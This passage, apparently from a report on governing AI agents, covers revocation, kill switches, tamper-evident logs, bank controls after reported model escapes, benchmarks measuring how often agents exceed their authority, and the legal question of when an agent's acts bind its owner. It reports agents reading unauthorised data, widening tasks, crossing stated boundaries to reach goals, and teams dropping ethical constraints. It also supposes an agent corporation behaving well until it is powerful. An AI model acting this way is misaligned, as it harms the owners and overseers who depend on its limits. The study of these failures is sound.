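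Revocation is for cases that expiry and completion don't cover. How quickly it takes effect depends on how often the enforcement point checks for it. If the enforcement point accepts a token until it expires, a revoked agent may be able to keep acting for hours. Oswal and Cadeddu's system checks a kill switch at every authorisation, so revocation takes effect at the agent's next action. They warn that this check must add little overhead. The switch must also work when other parts of the system have failed. Zhu keeps a small separate copy of the active leases with the stop control, so that a failure of the main records can't disable it.

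He also distinguishes three levels of stop. An agent can halt its own task, and a supervising agent can halt any agent's. A reviewing agent normally decides whether to stop a group of agents, though a person or an automatic safety trigger can stop the group if the reviewer has failed. Only a human can stop the entire organisation. The power to halt a task doesn't include the power to decide what happens instead, which seems wise. If the shop adopted this rule, its reviewing agent could stop a suspicious card order but could not pick another wholesaler.

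**Sub-agents** complicate revocation because they may keep running after the agent that started them has stopped. If the shop allowed the buying agent a helper, cancelling the buying agent's lease should cancel the helper's too. One way is to put the original lease number in every token derived from that lease, so that the payment tool rejects all of them once the owner cancels the number. The helper would still be running, though, and could keep sending emails from any account that didn't require a lease, or leave jobs running on another company's computers. The owner therefore needs a list of everything the agent started, as well as a way to block its payments.

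For **half-finished acts**, Zhu requires each type of action to have a rule, set in advance, for whether to finish or cancel it if the lease ends partway through. For a card order, the rule should depend on whether the wholesaler has accepted the order. The software can cancel until then. Once the wholesaler accepts, the shop owes the money whether or not the agent has a lease, and blocking the payment would only add a late fee. The payment should therefore go ahead under somebody else's authority while the owner tries to return the cards.

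### The log that recovery depends on

To clean up after a bad agent, the owner has to know what it did. Zhu's log records who acted, on which task, under which lease and which version of the policy, and when. It also holds digital fingerprints of the inputs and outputs. Software can replay these entries to reconstruct the shop's state at any moment, such as just before the agent went wrong. The replay must rebuild only the shop's records, without sending the orders again.

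A log of fingerprints can prove that a purchase order is the original, but it can't recreate one that somebody has deleted, so the shop needs separate copies of the documents. Zhu also marks everything derived from a faulty piece of work as unverified until someone checks it. If the buying agent had entered false sales figures, the managing agent's budget based on those figures would also be marked unverified.

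The log is useful only if the agent can't alter it. In Oswal and Cadeddu's system, each entry contains a fingerprint of what came before, so changing an old entry breaks the chain, and the system signs every entry with a secret key. They admit that someone who controlled both the database and the signing key could rewrite the whole history. Anyone with an earlier copy could show that the log had changed. The shop could get much of this benefit by sending a copy of the log to the owner's accountant each night. Completeness needs a separate check, because a log could be missing a week even if all its entries are genuine.

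After a failure, Zhu would start a fresh agent from the last good state and give it narrower rights and a description of the error. He advises against asking the old agent to reflect and try again, because whatever misled it may still be in its context.

### What US banks were doing in November 2026

Large companies have begun to apply these measures. In late November, Reuters reported that several large and mid-sized US banks were tightening controls on their internal agents after the OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents. No bank had suffered such an incident, but several had set up teams to study how the models escaped and whether their own systems had similar weaknesses.

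| Measure | What banks were doing |
|---|---|
| Access | Separating agents from critical systems; restricting their credentials and the activities open to them; isolating test environments from daily operations |
| Duration and volume | Limiting how long agents can keep working and how much they can do |
| Records | Logging which systems an agent used, what it did and whether a person approved; keeping passwords and logs out of agents' reach |
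| Impersonation | Studying how to detect an agent that uses an employee's credentials |
| Shutdown | Reviewing kill switches that disconnect an agent and identify any processes it created |
| Continuity | Testing backups for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews |

The shutdown measures directly address the problem of sub-agents. The backups matter little to the example shop, whose owner runs low on cards if she switches off her buying agents. But a bank that switches off a fraud-detection agent may let fraud through, so its staff will hesitate to switch it off unless something else can take over.

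The report relies on unnamed sources, and only one source described some of the measures, including the time limits and the backup tests. It names no bank that has adopted the full list. Several of the measures are reviews or studies, so the report is better evidence of what banks worry about than of how well protected they are.

### Enforcement outside the model and judgement inside it

One of Reuters' sources took the July episode to show that written instructions alone may not stop an agent. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that even a perfectly well-behaved model needs outside limits, because how much authority an agent should have depends on where the organisation uses it. They also object to checks that run inside the agent's own program, since whatever breaks the agent may break the checks too. An outside check is also predictable enough for the owner to test by submitting a $1,600 order and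 seeing whether the check blocks it.

One argument against outside checks is that they lack context. Software that sees two $1,400 orders can't distinguish an accidental duplicate from a sensible response to a sudden rush for cards. A good agent might work it out from the sales figures and the other order. Kaptein and colleagues also warn that constraints can push agents into actions that nobody anticipated. As models improve, the number of sensible actions that a fixed rule blocks may come to matter more than the number of foolish ones.

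Outside checks also take time, although the calculation adds very little. In Shajari's measurements, comparing two epoch numbers took less than 0.1 microseconds, and recalculating an agent's authority took about 4 microseconds. He measured these in a security configuration of the program, not in the trading system, and left out networks, databases and the AI model. In practice, most of the delay will come from the parts he left out and, above all, from waiting for a person to respond.

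A more serious problem arises when the enforcement point breaks down. It can fail closed, which stops all work, or fail open, which lets agents carry on unchecked. Oswal and Cadeddu accept that their design refuses every request during an outage. Bucci and colleagues also think refusal is the right default, but they allow exceptions, justified in advance, where stopping would do more harm than continuing, such as emergency access. Refusal is clearly right for the shop, because a few hours without ordering cards would do almost no harm, but it is less obviously right for a bank's fraud checks.

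Nobody in this debate has measured how much legitimate work such checks block. Zhu leaves the rate of wrongful refusals to future tests, and Oswal and Cadeddu report no outcomes from their pilots. There is better evidence on how often agents exceed their authority without such checks, which also matters to the comparison.

Much of the conflict disappears if the agents' judgement can only narrow what the rules allow, as the owner's sentence beside the lease's fields does. The buying agent should be free to cancel a permitted order that duplicates another, and the reviewing agent should be free to hold one that looks odd. Neither should be able to push through an order that the enforcement point has refused, however good its reasons, but it can send those reasons to the owner, who may raise the limit. The owner will sometimes miss a good purchase because she is asleep. At $1,500 a lease, that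 loss is small, but an organisation whose agents must respond within seconds would need to give them wider limits in advance and accept larger losses when they are wrong.

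## How often agents exceed the authority they are given

An enforcement point is worth more to an owner if her agents often try to exceed their leases. IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* reports on a survey of 202 IT and security leaders, in which 65% of companies had seen an agent act outside its intended scope. Of those companies, 29.2% noticed a measurable business effect, such as lost money or exposed data. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) describes a survey of 1,100 decision-makers, about a quarter of whom had seen an agent start an unapproved action.

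Neither survey gives the rate at which agents exceed their authority. The survey of 202 leaders, which a security company commissioned, counts a firm the same whether it had one incident or a thousand. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, do give rates, and researchers published three on this question in autumn 2026.

### Tasks with a tempting shortcut

In all three benchmarks, the agent has a task that is meant to be achievable within its authority, and it can also take an unauthorised action that looks useful. No software blocks that action, so the results show what agents do when only their own judgement can stop them.

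Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks expanded from 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. Each task has a "contract" that lists the user's instruction, what counts as finishing, and the specific actions the user has not authorised. In one task, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent oversteps if it posts a reply from the user's account. Every task also puts the agent under some pressure, such as a vague instruction, an old instruction that no longer applies or a shortcut that saves several steps. In 118 tasks, the pressure is malicious text planted by an outsider. The agent can question a simulated user, who refuses any unauthorised proposal but never volunteers the limits.

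Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, wrote 648 tasks with no attacker at all. They divide an agent's authority into four dimensions, which the buying agent in the example shop could exceed as follows:

- **Data:** it reads staff pay records while looking up card sales.
- **Tool:** it uses the payment tool when its task is only to compare prices.
- **Scope:** it orders wrapping paper as well as cards.
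- **Time:** it sets up a monthly reorder after the task is finished.

The temptation to exceed authority comes from what an agent finds through permitted actions. For example, an agent summarising a financial report for the marketing team sees a mention of an upcoming board meeting. It has not been instructed to look further, but it can open the confidential board minutes and add next quarter's budget plans to its summary.

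*OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studies a narrower problem, agents fetching private data that the request doesn't call for. A banking agent needs one tool to check a balance, but it may also retrieve the customer's transaction history and card details. The benchmark has 720 test requests in eight domains with six tools each. A third are precise, a third moderately specific and a third vague, and all three wordings of a request need the same tools. The score is the number of tools the agent calls divided by the number it needs.

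| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | How the researchers detect overstepping | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AuthorizationBench | 286 | 4 | A language model compares each run with the task's list of unauthorised actions | 19.2% of 6,864 runs |
| Authorization Drift Benchmark | 648 | 13 | A fixed rule matches the agent's tool calls against a list of violations | 3% to 61% of runs, depending on the model |
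| OverAct | 720 | 7 | A fixed rule compares the tools called with the smallest sufficient set | 1.18 to 2.39 times as many tools as needed, depending on the model |

### When agents overstepped

The 19.2% in AuthorizationBench is a share of whole runs, not of single actions. Zhang, Li and colleagues ran every task with four models, at low and high reasoning effort, in three harnesses (the programs that give a model its tools and keep it working). The lowest rate was 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the highest was 26.6%, for GLM 5.3. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's, so an owner who changes a model's harness should probably test the model again.

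Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.1% of the runs they completed, so a finished task is not evidence that the agent stayed within its authority. The rate of unauthorised actions was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%). Agents also did not reliably hold back when an unauthorised action would cause direct harm. In matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped in 17.9% of runs when it would and 20.8% when it wouldn't, which is not a statistically significant difference.

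In another set of matched pairs, agents surprisingly overstepped more often under ordinary pressure (23.5%) than under malicious instructions (17.6%). This may be because developers train models to recognise attacks, while a convenient shortcut looks like part of the job. An owner who protects her shop only against fraudsters would therefore miss much of the overstepping.

Cao and colleagues found that the models that completed the most tasks also tended to overstep the most. Three of their 13 models show this pattern.

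| Model | Finished the task | Overstepped | Finished without overstepping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 57% | 40% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 83% | 24% | 63% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 27% | 3% | 25% |

Llama-4-Maverick's 3% rate of overstepping isn't a reason to prefer it, because an agent that gets little done has few chances to overstep. But competence alone doesn't explain how often agents overstep. Two Qwen models each finished about 92% of tasks, yet one overstepped in 43% of runs and the other in 61%.

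Reading too much data was the most common violation for every model, and it usually happened in the first half of a run, while the agent was gathering information. In the second half, agents tended to widen the task or keep working too long. An owner could therefore limit what an agent may read at the start and have software check near the end whether the task is already complete.

In OverAct, the wording of the request mattered most. With precise requests, agents called almost exactly the tools they needed, but with vague ones they called about 2.7 times as many. Zhang, Wan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of costs. Suppose an agent thinks there is a probability p that the task needs a certain tool. If c⁺ is the cost of an unnecessary call and c⁻ is the cost of leaving out a necessary one, calling the tool is worthwhile when:

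p > c⁺ / (c⁺ + c⁻)

If a missing call is nine times as bad as an unnecessary one, the agent should call any tool with more than a 10% chance of being needed. A vague request leaves many more tools above 10% than a precise one does. The researchers don't claim that models calculate this, but the explanation fits their finding that making the models' output more or less random did not change how much they overstepped.

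### What reduced it

In AuthorizationBench, agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs where they asked the user a question before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the runs where they didn't. The difference remained after Zhang, Li and colleagues adjusted for model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. Asking may not be what reduced overstepping, though, because agents that ask could be more careful in other ways. The simulated user was also always available and answered consistently. A shop owner who gets 50 questions a day might start saying yes without reading them, as many of the Claude Code testers did with permission prompts.

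Zhang, Wan and colleagues tried five changes to the prompt. An exact list of permitted tools worked best, cutting the average ratio from about 1.7 to 0.96 while agents still called 95% of the tools they needed. But when the list included extra tools, agents used them roughly in proportion to how many there were, so a list copied from one lease to the next would give little protection. To write an exact list, someone must also know beforehand which tools the task needs, which is an old difficulty with least privilege. Asking agents to restate the user's request before acting didn't help.

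The same researchers also tested SelfAudit, a method that needs no list. The agent writes a reason for each planned tool call, based on the user's words, and then deletes the calls it can't justify. On moderate and vague requests, this cut the ratio from 2.28 to 1.68, but the share of necessary tools that agents called also fell, from 94% to 89%. The reduction depended mostly on deleting calls, since the ratio rose to 2.42 when agents wrote reasons but deleted nothing. An owner should therefore be wary of treating an agent's written justification as a safeguard on its own.

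Cao and colleagues tested a more elaborate set-up, in which the agent plans the whole task before carrying it out. One model overstepped its authority in 8% of runs, down from 61%. However, among the runs that stayed within bounds, the share that finished the task fell from 94% to 23%. Most of the apparent gain in safety seems to have come from agents getting less done.

All of these remedies work through the model's own behaviour. None of the three teams measured how much an enforcement point would have stopped.

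### Would the user have minded?

The rates would be misleading if the tasks were unrepresentative or the scoring too strict, and there is some truth in both objections.

Zhang, Li and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of them. That rate applies only to tasks like theirs, which are all based on known failures and include some pressure to overstep, with about 41% containing an attack. Cao and colleagues are more careful and call their benchmark a stress test, not an estimate of how often drift happens in ordinary use. They tested each task on two models and accepted it automatically only if the agent overstepped in at least two of eight trial runs. Tasks that still missed this threshold after revision, nearly half of the total, went to people for review. One of the two trial models later had the highest drift rate of all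 13 models, possibly in part because of this selection.

Some tasks may also have been impossible to complete within the agent's authority. A person checked 20 of Cao and colleagues' tasks and found a workable, authorised route in only 14. But in 86% of the tasks they analysed, at least one run finished without overstepping, so impossible tasks can't explain most of the violations, though they probably raise the rates somewhat.

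Vague instructions can make it unclear what the user authorised. OverAct's scoring is deliberately strict and counts as extra any call to a tool that the user's literal words don't require. To see whether users would agree, the researchers asked people to judge 340 of these calls.

| Wording of the request | Unwanted | Neutral | Wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 93.3% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Moderate | 79.0% | 13.3% | 7.6% |
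| Vague | 63.9% | 20.5% | 15.6% |
| All | 71.2% | 17.0% | 11.8% |

So these judges would not have minded nearly three in ten of the "violations". If the shop's owner asks "How are the cards doing?", for example, she may be glad to hear about returns as well as sales. But most of the extra calls were unwelcome even when the request was vague, so strict scoring overstates a real problem.

Other features of the tests lower the measured rates. AuthorizationBench and the drift benchmark count only the violations that their designers listed, so they would miss an agent overstepping in a new way. AuthorizationBench also limits each run to five minutes and 35 turns, which excludes violations that develop over days.

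All three benchmarks also leave out a harder case, in which the agent can reach its goal only by breaking the limit. *ScopeBench* (2026) covers this case for agents that look for security weaknesses in computer systems. When the only path to the goal crossed the stated boundary, models took it in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs. The example shop would face this if the only wholesaler with cards in stock had a minimum order of $1,800. The buying agent should then stop and report that it can't finish, but a model trained mainly to complete tasks may be bad at this.

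### What an organisation adds

These benchmarks test one agent at a time. In an organisation, agents can catch each other's mistakes, but each may see only part of the instructions.

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Anthropic, compared teams of agents with a single agent running on the same model. In ten of the twelve tasks, a simulated consultancy had to write a business plan for a client in a situation where real companies had made money through conduct that regulators later punished. In the other two, a software team had to build a news recommender, where false stories attracted more views, and a system for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, where missing cases saved money.

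In the study, "aligned" means following the standards that Anthropic publishes for Claude's behaviour. An agent can violate those standards without exceeding its authority, for example by writing an unethical plan that its principal authorised, so the study is indirect evidence about how often agents exceed their authority.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. In the consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher for ethics on a seven-point scale. Part of the gap arose because single agents refused more often and refusals got top marks, but a gap of 2.27 points remained after the researchers removed the refusals. Human raters, who didn't know which plans came from teams, also rated the teams' plans less ethical.

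The transcripts suggest two reasons. Managing agents divided the work into narrow tasks, and any constraint they didn't write into a task tended to disappear. This is how the owner's wish for returnable cards got lost between the managing agent and the helper. Objections also failed to spread. Agents that raised ethical concerns by email got no response, and their colleagues then left them out of later emails. In one software run, an agent asked a colleague to approve a method that promoted misinformation. The colleague had written a more balanced method but approved the request without mentioning the conflict.

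Changing the organisation's structure made little difference across 90 variants, and simply adding reviewers did not close the gap. Using a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, helped more. The ethics gap fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1, and almost vanished in the sepsis task, but it stayed at 0.14 in the news task. The two GPT models tested showed no consistent gap. The effect therefore doesn't occur in all AI organisations, and it may be even smaller in models released since. But an owner can't assume that a team will behave as well as its members do alone.

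A managing agent with power over the others doesn't necessarily solve this. In the experiment by Agachan and colleagues, reports were slightly worse when the manager could order revisions. The revisions seem to have caused the loss. The writing agent's first draft did not differ from the report of the team without a manager in measures such as length and hedging. When it had to revise, the writer typically kept 88% of its text and added cautious qualifications. Each revision was associated with a drop of 0.14 points in clarity on a five-point scale, although managers may have sent back weaker drafts more often. Two human raters preferred the reports from the team without a manager in 21 of 39 choices, which is too close to an even split to confirm the result.

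Agachan and colleagues measured the quality of reports, not whether agents exceeded their authority, but their advice still applies to the shop's reviewing agent. They conclude that a manager's power to reject work helps when the manager can verify something and does harm when the manager can only give an opinion. The reviewing agent can verify that an order is for cards, costs less than $1,500 and allows returns. If it sends orders back with a vague request to do better, it may only get a more cautious explanation of the same order.

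A reviewing agent may also miss unnecessary data access even if it runs on a different model from the agent it reviews. In OverAct, different models tended to pick the same extra tools, and the overlap between pairs of models averaged 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reviewer may therefore consider an unnecessary look at customer records sensible, because it would have done the same.

### What the rates mean for a busy firm

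Suppose a firm's agents take 5,000 actions a day, in 250 runs of 20 actions each. It would be wrong to multiply 5,000 by 19.2% and expect 960 unauthorised actions, because AuthorizationBench counts runs. Applied to runs, the rate gives 48 a day. Even that is too high unless every task contains a temptation like those in the benchmark. A better estimate is:

expected oversteps = runs × share of runs with a comparable temptation × rate when tempted

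If one run in ten contains such a temptation, the firm should expect about five oversteps a day. If one in 100 does, it should expect one every two days, or about 175 a year. Nobody has measured this share for ordinary business, and it affects the estimate far more than whether the model oversteps 10% or 27% of the time. On either assumption, a firm of this size would be very unlikely to go a year without an overstep.

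The oversteps would probably be concentrated in certain tasks. Cao and colleagues found that, for the three models with the highest drift rates, tasks that led to overstepping at least once did so in about 83% to 86% of repeated runs. A firm that gives its agents the same job 250 times a day might therefore see almost no violations, or the same violation almost every time. This consistency makes testing more useful than one would expect from the average rates. An owner can run each routine task several times in a copy of the shop's systems and check what the agent reads, sends and buys.

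She also needs to know which oversteps her controls would stop. The payment tool will block an $1,800 order from the buying agent. But the most common violation in the drift benchmark was agents reading more than they were allowed to, which a spending limit does not prevent. In the survey that IT Brew describes, only about a third of companies checked an agent's authorisation when it tried to act. In the shop, the lease's list of what the buying agent may read deserves as much care as the $1,500 budget, and software has to enforce both.

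## When an agent's act binds the organisation in law

Some oversteps will get past the shop's controls and reach other businesses. Suppose the buying agent emails a wholesaler it has used before and orders $1,800 of greeting cards on 30 days' credit. The email bypasses the ordering software, so nothing stops it. The lease allows only $1,500, but the wholesaler has never seen the lease. It ships the cards and sends the owner a bill.

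### Actual and apparent authority

Whether she has to pay depends on the law of agency, which deals with people who act for others. US courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. The institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) contains the main rules.

**Actual authority** is what the principal has granted. An agent has it when, at the time it acts, it reasonably believes from what the principal has communicated that she wants it to act that way. A buying agent whose lease sets a $1,500 limit can't reasonably believe that she wants it to place an $1,800 order. A $1,550 order is less clear if the owner also wrote "about $1,500" beside the lease's fields, unless the lease states that the figure in the fields prevails over such notes.

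**Apparent authority** exists when an outsider, such as a wholesaler taking an order, reasonably believes that the agent may act for the principal. That belief must come from something the principal said or did, not just from the agent's own claims.

| What happened before the $1,800 order | Does the order probably bind the owner? |
|---|---|
| She paid for three earlier orders of about $1,800 without comment | Yes, because her payments suggested that such orders were fine |
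| She cancelled the agent's lease but didn't tell the wholesaler | Yes, if past dealings gave the wholesaler reason to trust orders of this size |
| The agent claimed a $5,000 limit, and she had done nothing to suggest that it could buy for her | No, because the wholesaler's belief doesn't come from her |
| The wholesaler read a token that stated the $1,500 limit | No, because it knew the limit |

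The cancelled lease is the easiest of these to overlook. Under the Restatement, ending an agent's actual authority doesn't by itself end its apparent authority, which lasts as long as the outsider can reasonably believe the agent still has actual authority. An owner who revokes a lease in her software should also tell her regular suppliers.

She may have to pay even if she never presented the agent as her buyer. Under a rule called estoppel, this can happen if she carelessly let the wholesaler think the order was hers, or knew that it thought so and did nothing. The wholesaler must also have relied on that belief and been left worse off, for example by printing the shop's name on the cards.

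An agent's title can also matter. *Governing the autonomous enterprise*, a guide by the consultancy Thoughtworks, warns that outsiders will expect a "VP of Procurement" to have more authority than a "Junior Clerk", even if the software behind both has the same limits.

Internal limits on who can sign may not prevent a company from being bound. The Legal 500's *Who Can Bind Your Business?* (2026) describes a recent English case in which a company in a construction group tried to escape a promise to cover an insurer's losses. The company argued that the human employee who had signed as "Manager" was not a manager and had no authority to sign. The court found that a board resolution had given him actual authority, and that apparent authority would have bound the company anyway.

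### Software as a tool or an agent

These rules assume that the agent is a person. Under the Restatement, agency requires both sides to consent, and the agent owes the principal a duty of loyalty. Software can't consent or owe a duty. Deborah DeMott, the law professor who drafted the Restatement as its sole Reporter, therefore describes agentic AI as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". Mik (2026), in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, welcomes this description and complains that scholars too readily assume that software called an "agent" must be one in law. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues instead that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, so that businesses can't avoid responsibility by blaming faulty AI.

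The owner is responsible for her software under both views, but they may differ on the $1,800 order. If the buying agent is like an employee, the order binds her only if the wholesaler had good reason to trust the agent. If the agent is a tool, the order is her own act and the $1,500 limit is just a setting that failed, so the tool view could be harsher on her even though it sounds more sceptical about AI. *Artificial acceptance*, a note by the UK law firm Cripps, takes the tool view and concludes that people who use AI to accept contract terms must bear the risk.

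In practice the difference may be small. *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (McDermott Will & Emery, 2024) suggests asking whether customers can reasonably see a chatbot as the company's own instrument, and compares this to the test for apparent authority. Either way, a court would probably look at what the owner had led the wholesaler to believe.

In the US, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which almost every state has adopted, covers "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without a person reviewing each step. Two such programs can make a contract even if nobody knew its terms, so the owner can't refuse to pay merely because no human approved the order. But the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 protects such contracts only if the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", and other law determines when it is.

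### What courts have decided

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, Canada. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement discounts. The chatbot answered that passengers could claim the discount up to 90 days after the ticket was issued, but it linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which did not allow claims after travel.

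In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no duty to check one part of the site against another. He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

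The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. Rivers didn't apply agency law or find that the chatbot had made a contract. His reasoning would therefore help a customer whom the shop's AI had misinformed about returns more than it would help the wholesaler, which wants payment for an order.

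A Chinese court reached a different result in a case about a general-purpose chatbot. Li (2026), in *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*, reports that the chatbot gave a user the wrong location for a university campus and promised to pay 100,000 yuan if the answer was wrong. The Hangzhou Internet Court held that the promise didn't express legal intent and that the developer wasn't liable. The two rulings are compatible if the result depends on the job the company gave its chatbot. Air Canada used its chatbot to answer questions about its own fares, but a user has little reason to think that a developer has authorised its chatbot to promise payments of this kind.

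In August 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit considered a case about Perplexity's AI assistant, which shops on Amazon for its users. A lower court had granted Amazon an injunction in March because Perplexity had probably broken computer-access laws. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the appeal court reversed that decision because the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. According to Ballard Spahr (2026), the court regarded the assistant as "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes".

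The ruling came at a preliminary stage and wasn't about contracts, but it supports treating an AI agent's act as its user's act. The court stressed that the assistant relied on the user's direction and sent screenshots from the user's own computer (extract in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). A court might therefore rule differently on an agent that works alone for weeks on a developer's servers.

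In *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, Vogel (2026) reports that a California statute also stops companies from avoiding civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. But neither this statute nor any of the AI rulings above determines whether a business must pay for a purchase that exceeded its AI agent's limit.

### Approving an order afterwards

Suppose the wholesaler had read the $1,500 limit, so the $1,800 order didn't bind the shop. If the owner wants the cards anyway, she can adopt the order through **ratification**, which gives an unauthorised act the same effect as if the agent had had actual authority from the start. Thoughtworks describes Luna's hiring of staff for Andon Market as a decision that a human later ratified.

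Ratification requires the principal to know all the material facts, as DeMott explains in *Ratification*. If the managing agent's summary left out that the cards were non-returnable, the owner's approval might not count. A principal also can't ratify only part of a transaction, a rule included in Justia's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification*, a California jury instruction with notes on the case law. The owner couldn't keep all the cards, pay $1,500 and disown the other $300.

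She can ratify without writing anything. If she learns about the order and then sells the cards, a court may infer that she consented. Silence alone usually isn't enough, but it can be if past dealings led the wholesaler to expect an objection. DeMott adds that a principal who lets similar acts pass may give the agent authority for future ones. So if the owner sees over-limit orders in the log and does nothing, she may be raising the agent's legal limit while the lease still states $1,500. She should object to each order she doesn't want, and record that approving one order doesn't change the limit.

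The power to ratify can be unfair to the wholesaler. DeMott compares it to an option, because the owner could wait to see whether cards get cheaper elsewhere while the wholesaler believes it has made a sale. The shop could avoid this with a rule that the owner must decide within one working day and tell the wholesaler.

Ratification may not apply to software at all. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* describes a case where the court refused to find that companies had ratified an unlawful text message, because the sender wasn't their agent. If an AI system can't be an agent, a strict court might decide that its acts can't be ratified. The owner's approval could still create a new contract, but that contract would start on the day she approved.

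### Who can direct a company

If the company is incorporated in Delaware, as many US companies are, the owner can't give the managing agent a seat on its board. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites Delaware's rules that directors must be natural persons (human beings) and that the board manages the company or directs those who do. Board committees consist of directors, so the agent couldn't sit on those either.

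The board can delegate most daily decisions, but it may not abdicate its duty to direct the company. In *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), the Delaware Supreme Court accepted that a board could give a chief executive broad powers as long as it kept that duty. If the shop were a Delaware corporation, the owner could be its only director and still let the managing agent commit $10,000 a month. The spending limits, the log and the power to revoke leases would help her show that she was still directing the company. A board that handed everything to an AI agent and never looked at the results would have a weaker case. Some decisions, such as most mergers, also need a shareholder vote.

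### The A-corp proposal

Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a new kind of company for AI agents to run. They begin with the problem of identifying which AI took an action. In their example, a household asks an AI to speed up its internet connection. The AI makes 17 copies of itself and consults agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network, and nobody can tell which agent was responsible.

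One proposal is that the law needs two kinds of identity for AI agents. "Thin" identity connects an act to a responsible human. "Thick" identity picks out a group of AI systems that pursue the same stable goals, so that the law can penalise that group directly. On this view, the law needs both because even careful owners can't foresee or monitor everything their agents do.

People would own an A-corp and AI agents would run it. It could own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. A public registry would record its owners and its digital keys. Its managing agent would hold the master key and issue narrower tokens to other agents, and the registry could publish each token's limits. If the example shop were an A-corp, the wholesaler's software would look up the buying agent's limit and reject the $1,800 order. This would largely replace apparent authority with a check that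 takes less than a second. In return, the A-corp could never blame a sub-agent to disown an act that carried valid credentials. Its owners would normally lose no more than they had invested, but courts could reach their personal assets in cases such as fraud or inadequate funding.

Arbel and colleagues don't want the law to prescribe how agents share permissions, because they expect property to give agents a reason to share carefully. An agent needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal. If the managing agent gives broad permissions to an agent with different goals, that agent may spend the A-corp's money on its own projects or do something that leads to a lawsuit. The managing agent therefore has a reason to share broad permissions only with agents it is confident want the same things.

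Other agents would get narrow, temporary tokens. Suppose one copy of Claude is told to book a flight to Istanbul and another a flight to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul copy holds the key, it might let the Copenhagen copy research cars to the airport, and permit it to do more as trust grows. The Istanbul copy could also employ agents with very different goals by letting them use a small share of the A-corp's resources as they liked. A-corps that shared permissions badly would run out of money and disappear. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like single agents with coherent goals, which would take care to avoid paying damages.

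They doubt that voluntary adoption would be enough, since a pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle never chose to deal with it. They would eventually require AI agents that deal with the public to act through registered A-corps, and would require businesses to check their credentials.

### Objections to A-corps

One objection is that AI agents may not respond to the threat of losing assets. Arbel and colleagues reply that an agent doesn't need to fear anything, as long as it behaves as though it is pursuing a goal, but they don't test this assumption. In AuthorizationBench, agents overstepped about as often when doing so would cause direct harm as when it wouldn't. The agents weren't risking their own resources, however, so this isn't a direct test either. Noam Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents*, warns more generally that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may fail with agents that make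 uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

Ownership creates a further difficulty and seems to be the weakest part of the proposal. The assets meant to motivate the agents ultimately belong to people, who could take the money out and close the A-corp. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that owners might pay their agents "salaries" by letting them spend some of the assets on the agents' own goals. In the example shop, the owner would have to let the managing agent use the shop's money for purposes she hadn't chosen, which is what the leases are meant to prevent.

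The law professor Lynn LoPucki argued in 2018 for banning businesses run by algorithms, because he thought they would be useful mostly for crime. Such businesses could also move to countries with lax rules. Arbel and colleagues answer that a major country could make registration a condition of access to its markets and computing power.

An A-corp could also behave well until it was rich enough to do serious harm, or A-corps together could come to own much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that without A-corps, agents would gather resources where nobody could see them, whereas the state can tax or confiscate an A-corp's assets. These powers help only if the state uses them before the harm is done. The market would also remove badly run A-corps only after they had failed, and an A-corp with little money might be unable to pay its victims.

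The registry looks useful even if no companies are run by AI. An ordinary company could publish its agents' limits there, so a wholesaler could see the $1,500 limit before shipping any cards.

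## Which changes to the organisation are consequential

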